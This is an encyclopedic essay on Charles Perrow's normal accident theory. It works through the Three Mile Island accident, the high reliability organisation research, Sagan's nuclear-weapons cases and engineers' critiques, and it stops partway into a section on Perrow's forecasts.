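# Normal accident theory: Charles Perrow's argument that some complex systems must fail

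## What Perrow argued, and the accident behind it

Normal accident theory is an explanation from the sociology of organisations for why some hazardous technologies have accidents despite careful design and well-trained staff. The American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one in any system whose parts can affect one another in unplanned ways and which leaves no time to recover. Nuclear power was his main case, but he also applied the argument to chemical plants, aircraft, ships, weapons and genetic engineering.

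Perrow had made his name studying bureaucracies and, according to a profile in IEEE Spectrum, had paid no attention to industrial accidents until 1979. That year the President's Commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, asked him for a paper on its organisational side. He usually explained organisations by asking who held power in them, but he recalled in *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012) that this did not seem to work here, and that the trouble lay in how the plant's parts fitted together. He published the argument as an article, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), then gathered accidents from other industries and expanded it into a book. According to the New Haven Independent's obituary, *Charles Bryce Perrow, 94* (2019), the book had been cited more than 12,000 times.

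### The accident at Three Mile Island

The reactor, Unit 2 of the plant, had two separate loops of water. Water in the primary loop ran through the core, where the nuclear fuel heated it, and stayed liquid only because it was under very high pressure. It then passed through the steam generators, where its heat crossed into the secondary loop and boiled the water there. The steam drove the turbine and condensed, and the feedwater pumps returned the water to the steam generators. So the secondary loop both made electricity and carried heat away from the core.

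A tank called the pressurizer kept the primary loop at the right pressure. It held water with a cushion of steam above it, and a relief valve on top opened if the pressure climbed too high. The plant had no gauge for the water level in the core. The reactor vessel was always full in normal running, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, so staff judged the water level in the core by the level in the pressurizer. A reactor still produces heat after it shuts down because the radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. At first, this heat is about 6 percent of what fission had produced.

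The feedwater pumps stopped at 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, probably because a little water had leaked into the air lines that worked the valves of a water purifier. The plant then responded as its designers had intended. The turbine shut down within two seconds. With less heat leaving the primary loop, its pressure rose and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, the control rods dropped and stopped the fission.

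Emergency feedwater pumps then started, also as intended, but a valve was closed on each of their two lines. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test and had most likely never reopened them. An operator saw that the pumps were running. Two lights on the panel showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and he missed the other. Perrow notes that steam generators of this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 or 30 in other designs. The ones at this plant boiled dry in less than two. Eight minutes into the accident, someone found the closed valves and an operator opened them. The delay itself did little damage, but it gave a busy crew another problem to work out.

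The relief valve's failure mattered far more. The valve should have closed thirteen seconds into the accident, once the pressure had dropped, but it stuck open. The control room indicator showed only that a signal to close had been sent, so the crew believed the valve was shut for more than two hours while the primary loop drained through it. The company had installed this indicator after an earlier failure of the same valve. Perrow counts at least 11 failures of that type of valve at other plants.

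Two minutes into the accident, the pressure had fallen far enough to start the high-pressure injection pumps, which sent about 1,000 gallons of emergency water a minute into the primary loop. The operators now had contradictory readings. The low, falling pressure in the loop suggested a leak, but the high, rising level in the pressurizer suggested too much water. Soon steam bubbles were forming in the reactor and pushing water up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the core lost the water covering it.

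The operators had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill completely ("going solid"), because without its steam cushion a pressure shock could break pipes. About two and a half minutes after the injection pumps came on, an operator shut one down and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute. Later the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, and the crew turned those off too. The water level fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 a.m. the operators stopped the leak by closing a backup valve, but by then some 32,000 gallons of coolant, over a third of the total, had leaked out. More than half of the core melted. Little radiation escaped. The NRC estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray.

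The President's Commission spread the blame widely but put most of it on the operators. Perrow thought this unfair because cutting back the water could be called an error only in hindsight. The operators had to decide before anyone could know what kind of accident it was. As evidence, he cited the instructions that Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's builder, issued after the accident, which favoured keeping the injection pumps on. When a crew at another plant followed them some months later, the result was dangerous, and the next revision came closer to the old rule.

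Some of the facts count against Perrow's argument. One emergency procedure stated that a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve meant the valve was open, and the operators read about 230. They dismissed the reading because the valve had been leaking for weeks and the pipe always ran hot. That was reasonable enough at 4:30 in the morning, but in a better-maintained plant the reading would have been a clearer sign of an open valve.

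### Complexity and coupling

A system has interactive complexity, in Perrow's sense, when its parts can affect each other in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. In what he calls linear interactions, the ordinary kind, one step leads to the next in a planned or at least visible order. His encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* (2001) lists eight features of complex systems and their opposites.

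| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Unrelated equipment stands close together | Equipment is spread out |
| One part serves several others (common-mode connections) | Each connection has a single use |
| Subsystems interlock | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes for people, parts or supplies | Easy substitution |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls that affect each other | Single-purpose, separate controls |
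| Operators infer the system's state from indirect readings | Operators see it directly |
| Limited understanding of some processes | Extensive understanding |

Three Mile Island had several of these. The pressurizer level was an indirect measure of the water in the core, and the steam generators connected the two loops, so a fault in one upset the other.

The book's best illustration of parts interacting simply because they are close together is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a sunken wreck on the Mississippi. The crew felt only a slight jar, but the gash happened to fall where a cargo tank met the pump room. Oil seeped in, thinned in the heat, leaked past the seal around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated there and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engines.

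Complexity in this sense has little to do with advanced technology. Perrow classes fighter aircraft manufacturing as linear, though it is far from simple, and universities as complex. He also insists that complexity is a matter of degree, since most interactions are planned and visible even in the most complex systems.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait while people think, its steps must come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. The system has little to spare in supplies, equipment or staff. Its buffers, backups and substitutes are those the designers built in, whereas people in a loosely coupled system can often improvise. Improvisation is still possible under tight coupling, but it is risky to depend on. At Three Mile Island, staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for core cooling; one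 soon failed and the other ran for days.

Perrow sorts systems into a chart with four cells, according to whether they are linear or complex and whether they are loosely or tightly coupled. A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. The crew at Three Mile Island could not see how the failures were connected, and the decaying fuel kept producing heat while they tried to work it out. Chemical plants, aircraft and space missions are in the same cell. A dam is linear and tightly coupled. When part of it gives way, the engineers can understand what is happening and may still be unable to stop the failure from spreading to the rest.

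A university is complex but loosely coupled. Its people and departments affect each other in unplanned ways, but another teacher can cover an absent teacher's class, students can take many courses in a different order, and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, because a fault in the middle does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end, and workers can remove a bad item and carry on.

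Placing a system on the chart takes judgement, and people who know the book well can disagree. In a teaching summary of *Normal Accidents*, Piccard (2011) calls the assembly line tightly coupled because staff must react at once to a breakdown or produce a long run of defective goods.

### Two kinds of accident

Perrow uses "accident" for an event that damages a whole subsystem or more; a broken valve that affects nothing else is only an incident. In a component failure accident, one part fails, or several fail in a sequence the designers expected. In a system accident, his technical term for a normal accident, two or more failures interact in a way nobody anticipated and defeat the safeguards. Both kinds of accident begin with a broken part or a slip, often a trivial one.

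Few accidents are system accidents. US nuclear plants filed roughly 3,000 reports of safety-related events a year. According to Piccard, Perrow estimated that a tenth of those events were accidents and that 5 or 10 percent of the accidents were system accidents. That makes 15 to 30 system accidents a year across the industry, nearly all of them minor.

Perrow observed in 1981 that plant owners like to call an accident unique, an act of God for which nobody is liable. If they can't, they call it "discrete", meaning that one thing broke and somebody can fix it. Babcock & Wilcox did this after Three Mile Island, saying that a valve had stuck and the operators had failed to follow procedure. Calling it a system accident would mean admitting that the repaired plant could have another.

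Three Mile Island was a system accident by the definition above, because Perrow counts four failures, each of which the crew could have handled alone. But in *Getting to Catastrophe* he describes a normal accident more strictly, as one that happens although everyone tries very hard to be safe, and in *Accidents, Normal* he concedes that the people running Three Mile Island did not appear to have tried very hard. He argues that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had. The theory therefore depends more on his general argument than on this one case.

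### Why such accidents are inevitable, according to Perrow

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Every part can fail. Perrow counts six kinds of part (design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment), and people can make none of them perfect.
2. Nobody can foresee all the combinations of failures, because in a complex system failures can affect each other outside any planned sequence.
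3. Tight coupling leaves no time to understand an unforeseen combination before it spreads.
4. Added safeguards bring more parts and connections, and so further interactions that nobody has foreseen.

From these Perrow concludes that some combination will in the end get past the safeguards, however hard everyone tries.

A simple calculation, not Perrow's, illustrates the second premise. Operators testified that Three Mile Island had one or two thousand valves. One thousand valves form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and an engineer who spent one minute on each triple, day and night, would need about 316 years. Two thousand valves form about eight times as many triples. Almost all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody could find the dangerous ones by checking each in turn. The count alone does not show that a plant is dangerous. Perrow points out that the industry itself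 trained operators only for accidents the designers had anticipated, which generally had one major cause, because the possible accidents with several causes were nearly limitless.

By calling system accidents "normal", Perrow meant that they are a built-in property of the system, not that they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes in *Normal Accidents*. In the 1981 article, he makes the claim about many plants over a long time, writing that such accidents are bound to happen "at some plant at some time". If each plant has a chance p of a system accident each year, the chance of at least one in n plant-years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only as an example, a single plant running for 40 years has about a 4 percent chance of an accident, and a hundred such plants have about a 98 percent chance of at least one between them.

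The sum comes out that way only if p stays constant. If each year's experience cut the risk fast enough, the total could stay small forever, and nothing in the four premises rules this out. Perrow partly concedes this. In *Accidents, Normal* he writes that many systems began as complex and tightly coupled, and that almost all of them, including air traffic control, found ways to become more linear or more loosely coupled. He adds that nuclear plants may eventually do the same. Accidents are therefore inevitable only as long as a system remains complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow thinks that trying harder without changing that structure cannot work.

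### Who should be in control

Perrow argued that better management would not solve the problem, because tight coupling and complexity make opposite demands on it. Tight coupling requires central control, because when a process is fast and its steps must come in a fixed order, operators need to carry out set procedures at once, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity requires local judgement, because only the people next to the equipment have much hope of understanding an unexpected interaction of small failures, and they must be free to depart from the procedure when it does not fit.

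The crew at Three Mile Island followed the rule against letting the pressurizer fill, which was the wrong rule for that accident. But if they had routinely overridden rules based on their own reading of the instruments, they might have handled other situations worse.

Perrow doubted that any organisation could be centralised and decentralised at the same time. He found that risky systems tended to be too centralised, which he attributed to the preferences of managers and designers. He saw no clear solution except to redesign the systems, which would make them much less efficient.

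### What Perrow wanted done

A system can be prone to system accidents without doing much harm, so that alone is not a reason to close it. Perrow's policy depends on a separate quantity, catastrophic potential, which is the capacity to kill very many people or ruin large areas in one event. He also gives more weight to victims who have no say in the risk, such as bystanders and future generations, than to operators and passengers, who have at least some.

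In the book, Perrow then weighs each technology's catastrophic potential against the cost of doing without it. He would abandon systems whose potential for catastrophe is high and whose alternatives cost little, including nuclear power and nuclear weapons. He would restrict a middle group, which included some shipping and DNA research, and would tolerate and improve the rest, among them chemical plants, mining and air traffic control. *Accidents, Normal* keeps the same outline: abandon some systems, scale others back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. One of his examples is the spent-fuel pool on top of some reactors, for which he could see no engineering need. By 2012 his favoured remedy was to build systems out of modules, so that a failure in one does not spread to the others.

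The step from theory to policy is the weakest part of the book. Perrow called his weighing of costs "impressionistic", and a reviewer in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* (1985) found the economics superficial. The reviewer's better objection was that Perrow left out ordinary pollution because it is not an accident. This is a strange omission in a comparison of energy sources, since burning coal causes harm even when nothing goes wrong.

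Perrow partly came round to that view. At 81 he told IEEE Spectrum that nuclear plants could be safer than he had once thought and that the alternative, global warming, now frightened him more. Six years later, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, he wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that existing nuclear plants, which could not be split into modules or decentralised, should be shut down.

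## The case that such accidents can be prevented

In the mid-1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that a few organisations ran hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory seemed to predict. They called these high reliability organisations and studied them at work. Bourrier (2011), in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*, names the first three cases: the US air traffic control system, the electricity operations of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and two US Navy aircraft carriers in peacetime. The group later added Diablo Canyon, the utility's nuclear plant.

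Their theory holds that organisations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties". *High reliability organizations* quotes this summary from Scott Sagan, a political scientist who became the theory's best-known critic.

### What the researchers saw

The carriers were the most extreme case. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987), an officer compares a carrier to San Francisco airport cut down to one short, rocking runway, with planes landing and taking off at the same time, crews refuelling aircraft while the engines run, and live bombs lying about. Many of the crew were about 20 years old. Nearly all of them moved on within forty months, and half the officers changed every year.

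A plane lands on a carrier by hooking a cable, and the crew must adjust the braking machinery for each plane's weight and speed. Four engines do the braking. A separate team sets each engine by hand, in its own compartment, while as many as a dozen people around the ship listen in. By April 1987, planes had landed this way on the carrier Enterprise 250,000 times, which took about a million settings, and the ship's records showed no aircraft lost because of a wrong setting. Experienced crew estimated that there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. The Navy keeps no record of errors that someone corrects in time, so nobody can tell from these figures how often the checks saved a plane.

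Air traffic controllers and grid operators relied on more ordinary methods, namely careful selection, long training and stable teams.

Roberts proposed that an organisation counts as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by the engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), objects that almost any organisation would pass this test. If disaster is possible at every second, a single day offers 86,400 chances to fail, and an organisation could have an accident daily and still qualify. The paper proposes comparing accident rates for the same activity over the same period, and notes that carrier landings have a relatively high rate. The carriers' record is therefore impressive mainly because the task is so hard.

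### Four practices

The Berkeley group and the psychologist Karl Weick credited four practices with these results. One was agreement about goals. La Porte and Paula Consolini reported in 1991 that leaders gave safety and performance equal priority and that people throughout the organisation accepted this.

Another was a culture that combined central and local control, which Perrow had thought hardly possible. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but even the lowest-ranked sailor on the flight deck must halt operations on seeing a danger, without asking anyone, and is not punished for being wrong. Weick argued that training and shared habits take the place of many central orders, because people who have learned the same responses will make compatible decisions on their own.

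The researchers also stressed learning. An organisation that must avoid disasters can learn from near misses, simulations and stories instead. Rochlin and colleagues describe a carrier as "one gigantic school". When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment rise.

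The last practice was redundancy, in people as well as equipment. Units normally worked below capacity so that they could take over one another's tasks, and most officers could do several jobs besides their own.

Such a culture is hard to keep, as writers sympathetic to the theory admit. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville surfaced beneath a Japanese fishing vessel and sank it. An article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2003), blames crew members who did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. According to the article, the submarine had gone from high to low reliability within hours.

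### Sagan's test: the nuclear arsenal

Sagan replied to the Berkeley group in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system to see which theory explained them better. This test case favoured the Berkeley group, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident. Perrow had classed military early warning as a complex, tightly coupled system.

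One of Sagan's main cases was a bomber crash near Thule, an American air base in Greenland with a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders in the United States had to work out whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a link had broken. Commanders faced this problem in November 1961, when Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, lost contact with all its missile-warning stations at once. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all passed through one relay station in Colorado.

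The Air Force therefore gave Thule several independent means of reporting. Besides the ordinary links, the base had a bomb alarm, with sensors that would signal a nuclear explosion. A B-52 bomber also circled nearby so that its crew could report whether the station was still there. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs because it was on airborne alert, ready to attack if war broke out.

On 21 January 1968 cushions beside a hot-air vent in the bomber caught fire. The crew could not put the fire out, and they bailed out after the plane lost power. The plane crashed on the sea ice about seven miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. Gary Moore, who worked in the building through which the bomb-alarm cables ran, saw the crash; according to his friend Wentworth, the plane narrowly missed the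 building.

The Air Force had sent the bomber to prevent a false alarm. Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if it had hit the station and a bomb had exploded. The radar link would have gone dead, the bomber would have stopped answering, and the bomb alarm would have signaled a nuclear explosion. A Soviet attack would have looked the same, so the accident could have caused a convincing false alarm.

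The Pentagon ended the airborne alert flights only after this crash, although armed B-52s had already crashed at Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and on the coast of Spain in 1966 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Sagan thought that organisations with interests to defend often learn the wrong lesson from an accident, or none. According to Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, Sagan traced poor training and learning in *The Limits of Safety* to rivalry between the many organisations involved, pressure to keep operations going and "macho" values. Perrow welcomed this as a further reason to expect accidents, since he had said little about group interests in his own theory.

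Leveson, Dulac and colleagues observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009) that the near misses can be taken as evidence of either luck or robust defences. At Goldsboro, three of the four safety devices on one bomb failed, which is alarming, but the fourth held, as a backup is meant to. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's own mixed verdict that the military had less success than the public knew but "more success than we should have reasonably expected".

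In 1994 the two camps debated in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. According to Bourrier, La Porte denied that his group's work competed with Perrow's and presented it as a continuation. Perrow disagreed, and he suspected the researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied to judge them. There is some basis for the suspicion, since Rochlin and colleagues published their carrier article in a Navy journal, thanked the Navy as "our gracious host" and warned against cuts to training time at sea. But Perrow and Sagan had worked mainly from documents written after something had gone wrong, which leave out the days when the checks worked. Rochlin had doubts about the label "high reliability organizations", because it implied that the group was judging them against an absolute, fixed standard. He thought "reliability-seeking" organisations might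 have been a better name.

### How a backup can make things worse

Sagan developed the argument about redundancy further in later papers, including one about guards at nuclear plants. He gave three reasons why an extra safeguard may reduce safety.

The simplest case is common-mode failure, in which one cause disables several parts. If two pumps each fail one time in a hundred, and the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. But if a shared cause, such as a power cut, also disables both pumps one time in a thousand, they fail together about one time in 900, and adding more pumps cannot bring that below one in a thousand. Dulac and colleagues give the real example of a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines after leaving Miami in 1983, because mechanics had left the same rubber seals off each engine.

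If the same cause can disable both a system and its backup, the backup helps less, but that alone doesn't make the system less safe than before. The backup does so only if it adds a danger of its own, as the bomber did at Thule, or as an extra guard might by helping thieves.

People may also rely on each other's checks. If one inspector catches 90 percent of faults, two such inspectors working independently would catch 99 percent. If each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 65 percent, together they catch about 88 percent, which is worse than one careful inspector alone. In this illustration the slackening has to be large, because the pair does worse only if each inspector's rate falls below about 68 percent.

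Finally, people who feel protected may take greater risks. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber O-rings, and Dulac and colleagues write that managers launched in cold weather partly because they trusted the second ring to hold if the first failed. Instead, the failure of the first ring led to the failure of the second.

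None of this shows that redundancy usually backfires. In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn replies that Sagan's argument proves only that plants need to think carefully about the size of a guard force. Bunn notes that Sagan acknowledges more guards might still bring a large benefit. The Navy had taken some of the necessary care on its carriers. Rochlin and colleagues say that separate teams set the four arresting engines in separate compartments, so the engines could all be set wrong at once only if the mistake came from the control tower, where the Navy had added other checks.

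### The engineers' objection

Dulac, Marais and Leveson come from a different tradition, system safety, which treats safety as control over the behaviour of a whole system. They accept much of Perrow's case against redundancy and cite an accident of the kind he describes. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that the designers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose inside the Fermi reactor in Michigan. It blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

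The engineers reject Perrow's premise that added safeguards in general make a system more complex. They argue that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that better methods often make it simpler. A designer can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary functions or separate parts that do not need to affect each other. Connectors that fit only the right socket prevent some wiring errors without adding a second person to check the wiring.

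Designers also don't need to foresee every accident, since a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone knowing why it might sink. This is a good answer to the problem of endless combinations of failures, but it addresses a slightly different claim from Perrow's. Lifeboats reduce an accident's catastrophic potential by saving passengers, but they don't make the ship less likely to sink.

The engineers also think Perrow was wrong to define accidents in terms of failures, because a system can have an accident when nothing has failed. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software treated a stray signal from the legs, as they unfolded during the descent, as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers knew about such signals, and the software did what its specification required. More reliable legs or a second copy of the software would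 not have helped.

This adds accidents without failures to the ones Perrow worried about, but it also suggests a more manageable way to search for causes. An engineer can start from the event to avoid, such as the engines stopping too early, ask what might cause it, and build in a control, without checking millions of combinations of broken parts. The method depends on someone thinking of the right event. Dulac and colleagues claim only that it can rule out whole classes of accident, and they agree that usually nobody can predict every accident.

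### Were the reliable organisations ever complex?

The engineers criticise the Berkeley group more strongly, arguing that the organisations it praised were neither complex nor tightly coupled, so their good records support Perrow's theory. Their main example is air traffic control. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, reserved different airspace for different kinds of flying, and set strict rules for handing a plane from one controller to the next. Above all, controllers keep planes far apart, which gives them time to correct a mistake before it causes an accident.

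Nearly everyone agrees on this example. Rochlin and colleagues had written that controllers "deliberately stay far away from the edge" and keep planes five miles apart. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow also credits separation rules and narrow routes with loosening the system. However, in a footnote to *Normal Accidents* that Leveson and colleagues quote, he had admitted that he might have inferred how complex and coupled a system was from how often it had accidents. His example was air traffic control. The engineers avoid this circular reasoning by pointing to features of the design.

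The charge is less convincing for the carriers. Dulac and colleagues rely on a remark by La Porte and Consolini that people in these organisations have "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their work. Yet Rochlin and colleagues wrote that nobody, on or off the ship, could know the content and order of every task. Fuel, running engines and bombs also sit close together on the deck, and Perrow counts such closeness as a mark of complexity. Dulac and colleagues have a better case on coupling, since a carrier in peacetime can usually delay or divert its planes. Their argument also leaves out Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant and therefore the kind of system Perrow had in mind.

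Even if the carriers were complex, their methods may not work elsewhere. The sailor can only decide to halt a landing, which is nearly always safe. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of a plane taking off from another runway, and Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind. The pilot cannot see enough of the system to choose well, so the remedy has to come from the people who design the runways and procedures.

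People also agree about safety more easily when they have little else to achieve. A carrier in peacetime loses little by canceling flights in bad weather. NASA could not wait so easily. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, it sent shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the International Space Station, while managers said that safety came first. Dulac and colleagues add that carriers themselves do worse under the stress of combat, but one of their examples, the grounding of the Enterprise, does not fit, because Rochlin and colleagues connect it with a training exercise off San Diego.

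### What a simpler design costs

Perrow agrees with the engineers more than they suggest. He too wanted designers to make dangerous systems simpler and more loosely coupled. The main question is whether designers can do this and still have the systems do what they were built to do.

Such accidents can sometimes be prevented by making the system simpler, without losing what it was built to do. Perrow points out that the jet engine is less complex than the piston engine it replaced, and airlines lost nothing by the change. Dulac and colleagues write that simpler, decoupled designs "can usually achieve the same basic goals". They offer no count to support "usually", and in several of their own examples, safety meant giving up a lot. An aircraft carrier would have fewer accidents if only the best pilots landed, slowly and in good weather, but it would no longer train crews for war. Air traffic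 control has stayed safe partly by changing very little in thirty years, and Leveson and colleagues say that this has held down capacity and threatens gridlock.

Nuclear power shows how much depends on design. Perrow treated American plants as typical of the technology. Leveson and colleagues object that engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled to make a plant, even if nuclear reactions themselves are hard to control. Perrow reports that Canada's reactors are said to be safer and more forgiving than American ones, and far less efficient. American utilities had taken a small reactor design from the Navy and, to produce cheaper electricity, enlarged it to a size he considered unsafe.

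An engineer can estimate what the safer plant would cost, but Dulac and colleagues accept that whether the extra safety is worth the money is a moral and political question.

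## Whether the record of disasters supports the theory

The Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and Exxon Valdez disasters all happened after Perrow published his book in early 1984. A review of *Normal Accidents* in *Technology Review* (2000) said they had confirmed the book's warnings "perfectly". Perrow disagreed. He wrote in *Accidents, Normal* that none of the four was truly a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes.

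He later reached the same conclusion about BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the meltdowns at Fukushima. Perrow wrote in *Getting to Catastrophe* that complexity and coupling had contributed to these accidents, but bad management had caused them. He made a similar argument about the 2008 financial crisis. Tight coupling let the failures spread, but risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies and some big investors had warned of trouble for years, and Goldman Sachs was betting against the loans it sold.

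The case against Fukushima's managers is detailed. The plant's engineers had expected a wave of at most 10.5 feet and relied on a 13-foot cliff for protection, but the tsunami of March 2011 was between 30 and 46 feet high. The emergency generators were reportedly in a basement, where a flood could reach them. Perrow (2011) reports in *Fukushima, risk, and probability* that a member of Japan's parliament had raised the tsunami danger with the plant's owner, Tepco, at least 20 times in 2003, and that a seismologist had resigned from a safety board in 2006 because it paid too little attention to such risks. Yet in November 2011 he still gave Fukushima as an example of the unpredictable, cascading disasters that normal accidents produce (Perrow, 2011). He ruled it out as a normal accident only in 2012, after Tepco admitted that it had ignored warnings.

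After these verdicts, the remaining evidence for the theory is Three Mile Island, several close calls at other nuclear plants, and the chemical, aircraft and shipping accidents in the book, which killed people but were not catastrophes. This doesn't refute Perrow, who always said that system accidents were rare. But the worst disasters since 1984 don't confirm his theory either, so the case for it depends heavily on whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident.

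### The warnings before Three Mile Island

In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins argues that the accident was not normal in Perrow's sense. In his view, management failures, most importantly failures to pass on information, readily explain it, as they explain many other accidents. There is plenty of evidence for this explanation.

On 24 September 1977, eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio nuclear plant whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The operators saw the water level rise in the pressurizer and cut back the injection pumps, as the crew at Three Mile Island later did. According to Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, the two events were almost identical for the first twenty minutes. Then an operator at Davis-Besse worked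 out what was wrong. The reactor was running at only about 9 percent of capacity, and the core was not damaged.

Babcock & Wilcox sent an engineer to investigate. According to Perrow's 1981 article, the engineer wrote a memo proposing that the company warn every plant with this equipment not to cut back the pumps too early. His superior circulated the memo, and the one colleague who answered had misunderstood it. The training department said operators already had such instructions. The engineers then sent the memo to the customer service division, where a manager said he had given it to two subordinates, neither of whom could remember it. One engineer kept telephoning for months. Finally a colleague met the manager at the water cooler, and the manager said something like "it's okay, no problem". The colleague could not tell which problem he meant and did not pursue it. The company sent the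 warning soon after the accident at Three Mile Island.

Another warning came from Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility that was thinking of buying a similar reactor. He described the same contradictory readings and how operators might respond by cutting back the water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission received his report in November 1977 and told nobody. Babcock & Wilcox received it the following April and replied nine months later, two months before the accident, that it had already considered these matters.

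The plant's owner also broke its own rules. Its procedures required staff to close the backup valve whenever the drain pipe below the relief valve was hotter than 130°F. The pipe had been well above that temperature for weeks, but the backup valve was still open on the morning of the accident. Closing it would have prevented the leak.

Perrow knew about the memo and the Michelson report, and in 1981 he argued that such warnings stand out only in hindsight. Utilities were then sending the regulator about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year, and it had no reasonable way to analyse them. The customer service manager denied that communication had failed. He said he had given the memo a low priority because new safety rules had brought him more urgent work, and Perrow believed him. Some experts at the company also feared that following the memo would overfill the pressurizer. Perrow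 also did not think faster communication would help, since connecting every plant, laboratory and agency would overwhelm them all with signals.

This reply works well for the 2,000 reports but less well for the memo. The builder's own engineers didn't need hindsight, because they had identified the danger from a real event before the accident and had spent months asking for an answer. Perrow's reply also fits badly with his verdict on Fukushima. He wrote in 1981 that investigators dig through the wreckage until they find something that can pass for an unheeded warning, and Tepco could have said the same in its defence. He gives no rule for distinguishing warnings that managers should have heeded from those that only look important afterwards.

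Hopkins therefore has the better case on whether this accident was preventable. It is less clear that heeding the memo would have made the industry much safer, because the instructions Babcock & Wilcox sent afterwards led to a dangerous event at another plant.

### Two meanings of "inevitable"

Any fixed risk eventually produces an accident, as the earlier calculation showed. This makes accidents inevitable only in a weak sense, which applies equally to lifts and dams and does not depend on complexity.

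Perrow makes the stronger claim that effort cannot reduce the risk below some minimum as long as a system remains complex and tightly coupled. That minimum matters a lot in the long run. Suppose, for illustration, that a reactor starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year. If that risk never changed, 10,000 reactor-years would bring a 63 percent chance of at least one accident. If the industry halved the risk after every 1,000 reactor-years, the chance would never exceed about 18 percent, however long the reactors ran.

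Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima support only the weak sense of the theory. They show that people who run dangerous plants sometimes make terrible mistakes, but safety efforts at those plants were not thorough enough to test whether some accidents are unavoidable. The same is true of Three Mile Island, as Perrow admits. The near misses with nuclear weapons that Sagan describes are better evidence, since the armed forces had every reason to be careful. But Sagan blamed them partly on rivalry and pressure to keep operations going, and an organisation might reduce both without making the system simpler.

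Civil aviation is evidence against an unavoidable minimum accident rate, or at least against a high one. Perrow classes aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet he writes in *Accidents, Normal* that the accident rate has fallen and that commercial flying is safer than being at home. He adds that some crashes are still inherent in the system. He may be right, but a minimum that low would be no reason to give up flying.

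Perrow also explains why organisations often fail to make the effort. Owners want more output, investigators with an interest in the result blame the operators, and companies leave the public to bear much of the cost of accidents. If these pressures never go away, disasters may be inevitable in practice even where better management could have prevented each one. Perrow would then have been right that disasters are inevitable but wrong about why. Le Coze (2015) raises this possibility in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

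Hopkins (1999) objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that adding group interests and power to the theory replaces it instead of expanding it. He has a point, because owners can put the same pressure on the people running a mine or a dam, and Perrow classes mines and dams as linear systems.

### Perrow's forecasts

Perrow made two forecasts about nuclear power. In one, from 1981, he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American plants before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more in the next five years. The plants would run for about 400 reactor-years in that time, so he was predicting about one every 25 reactor-years.

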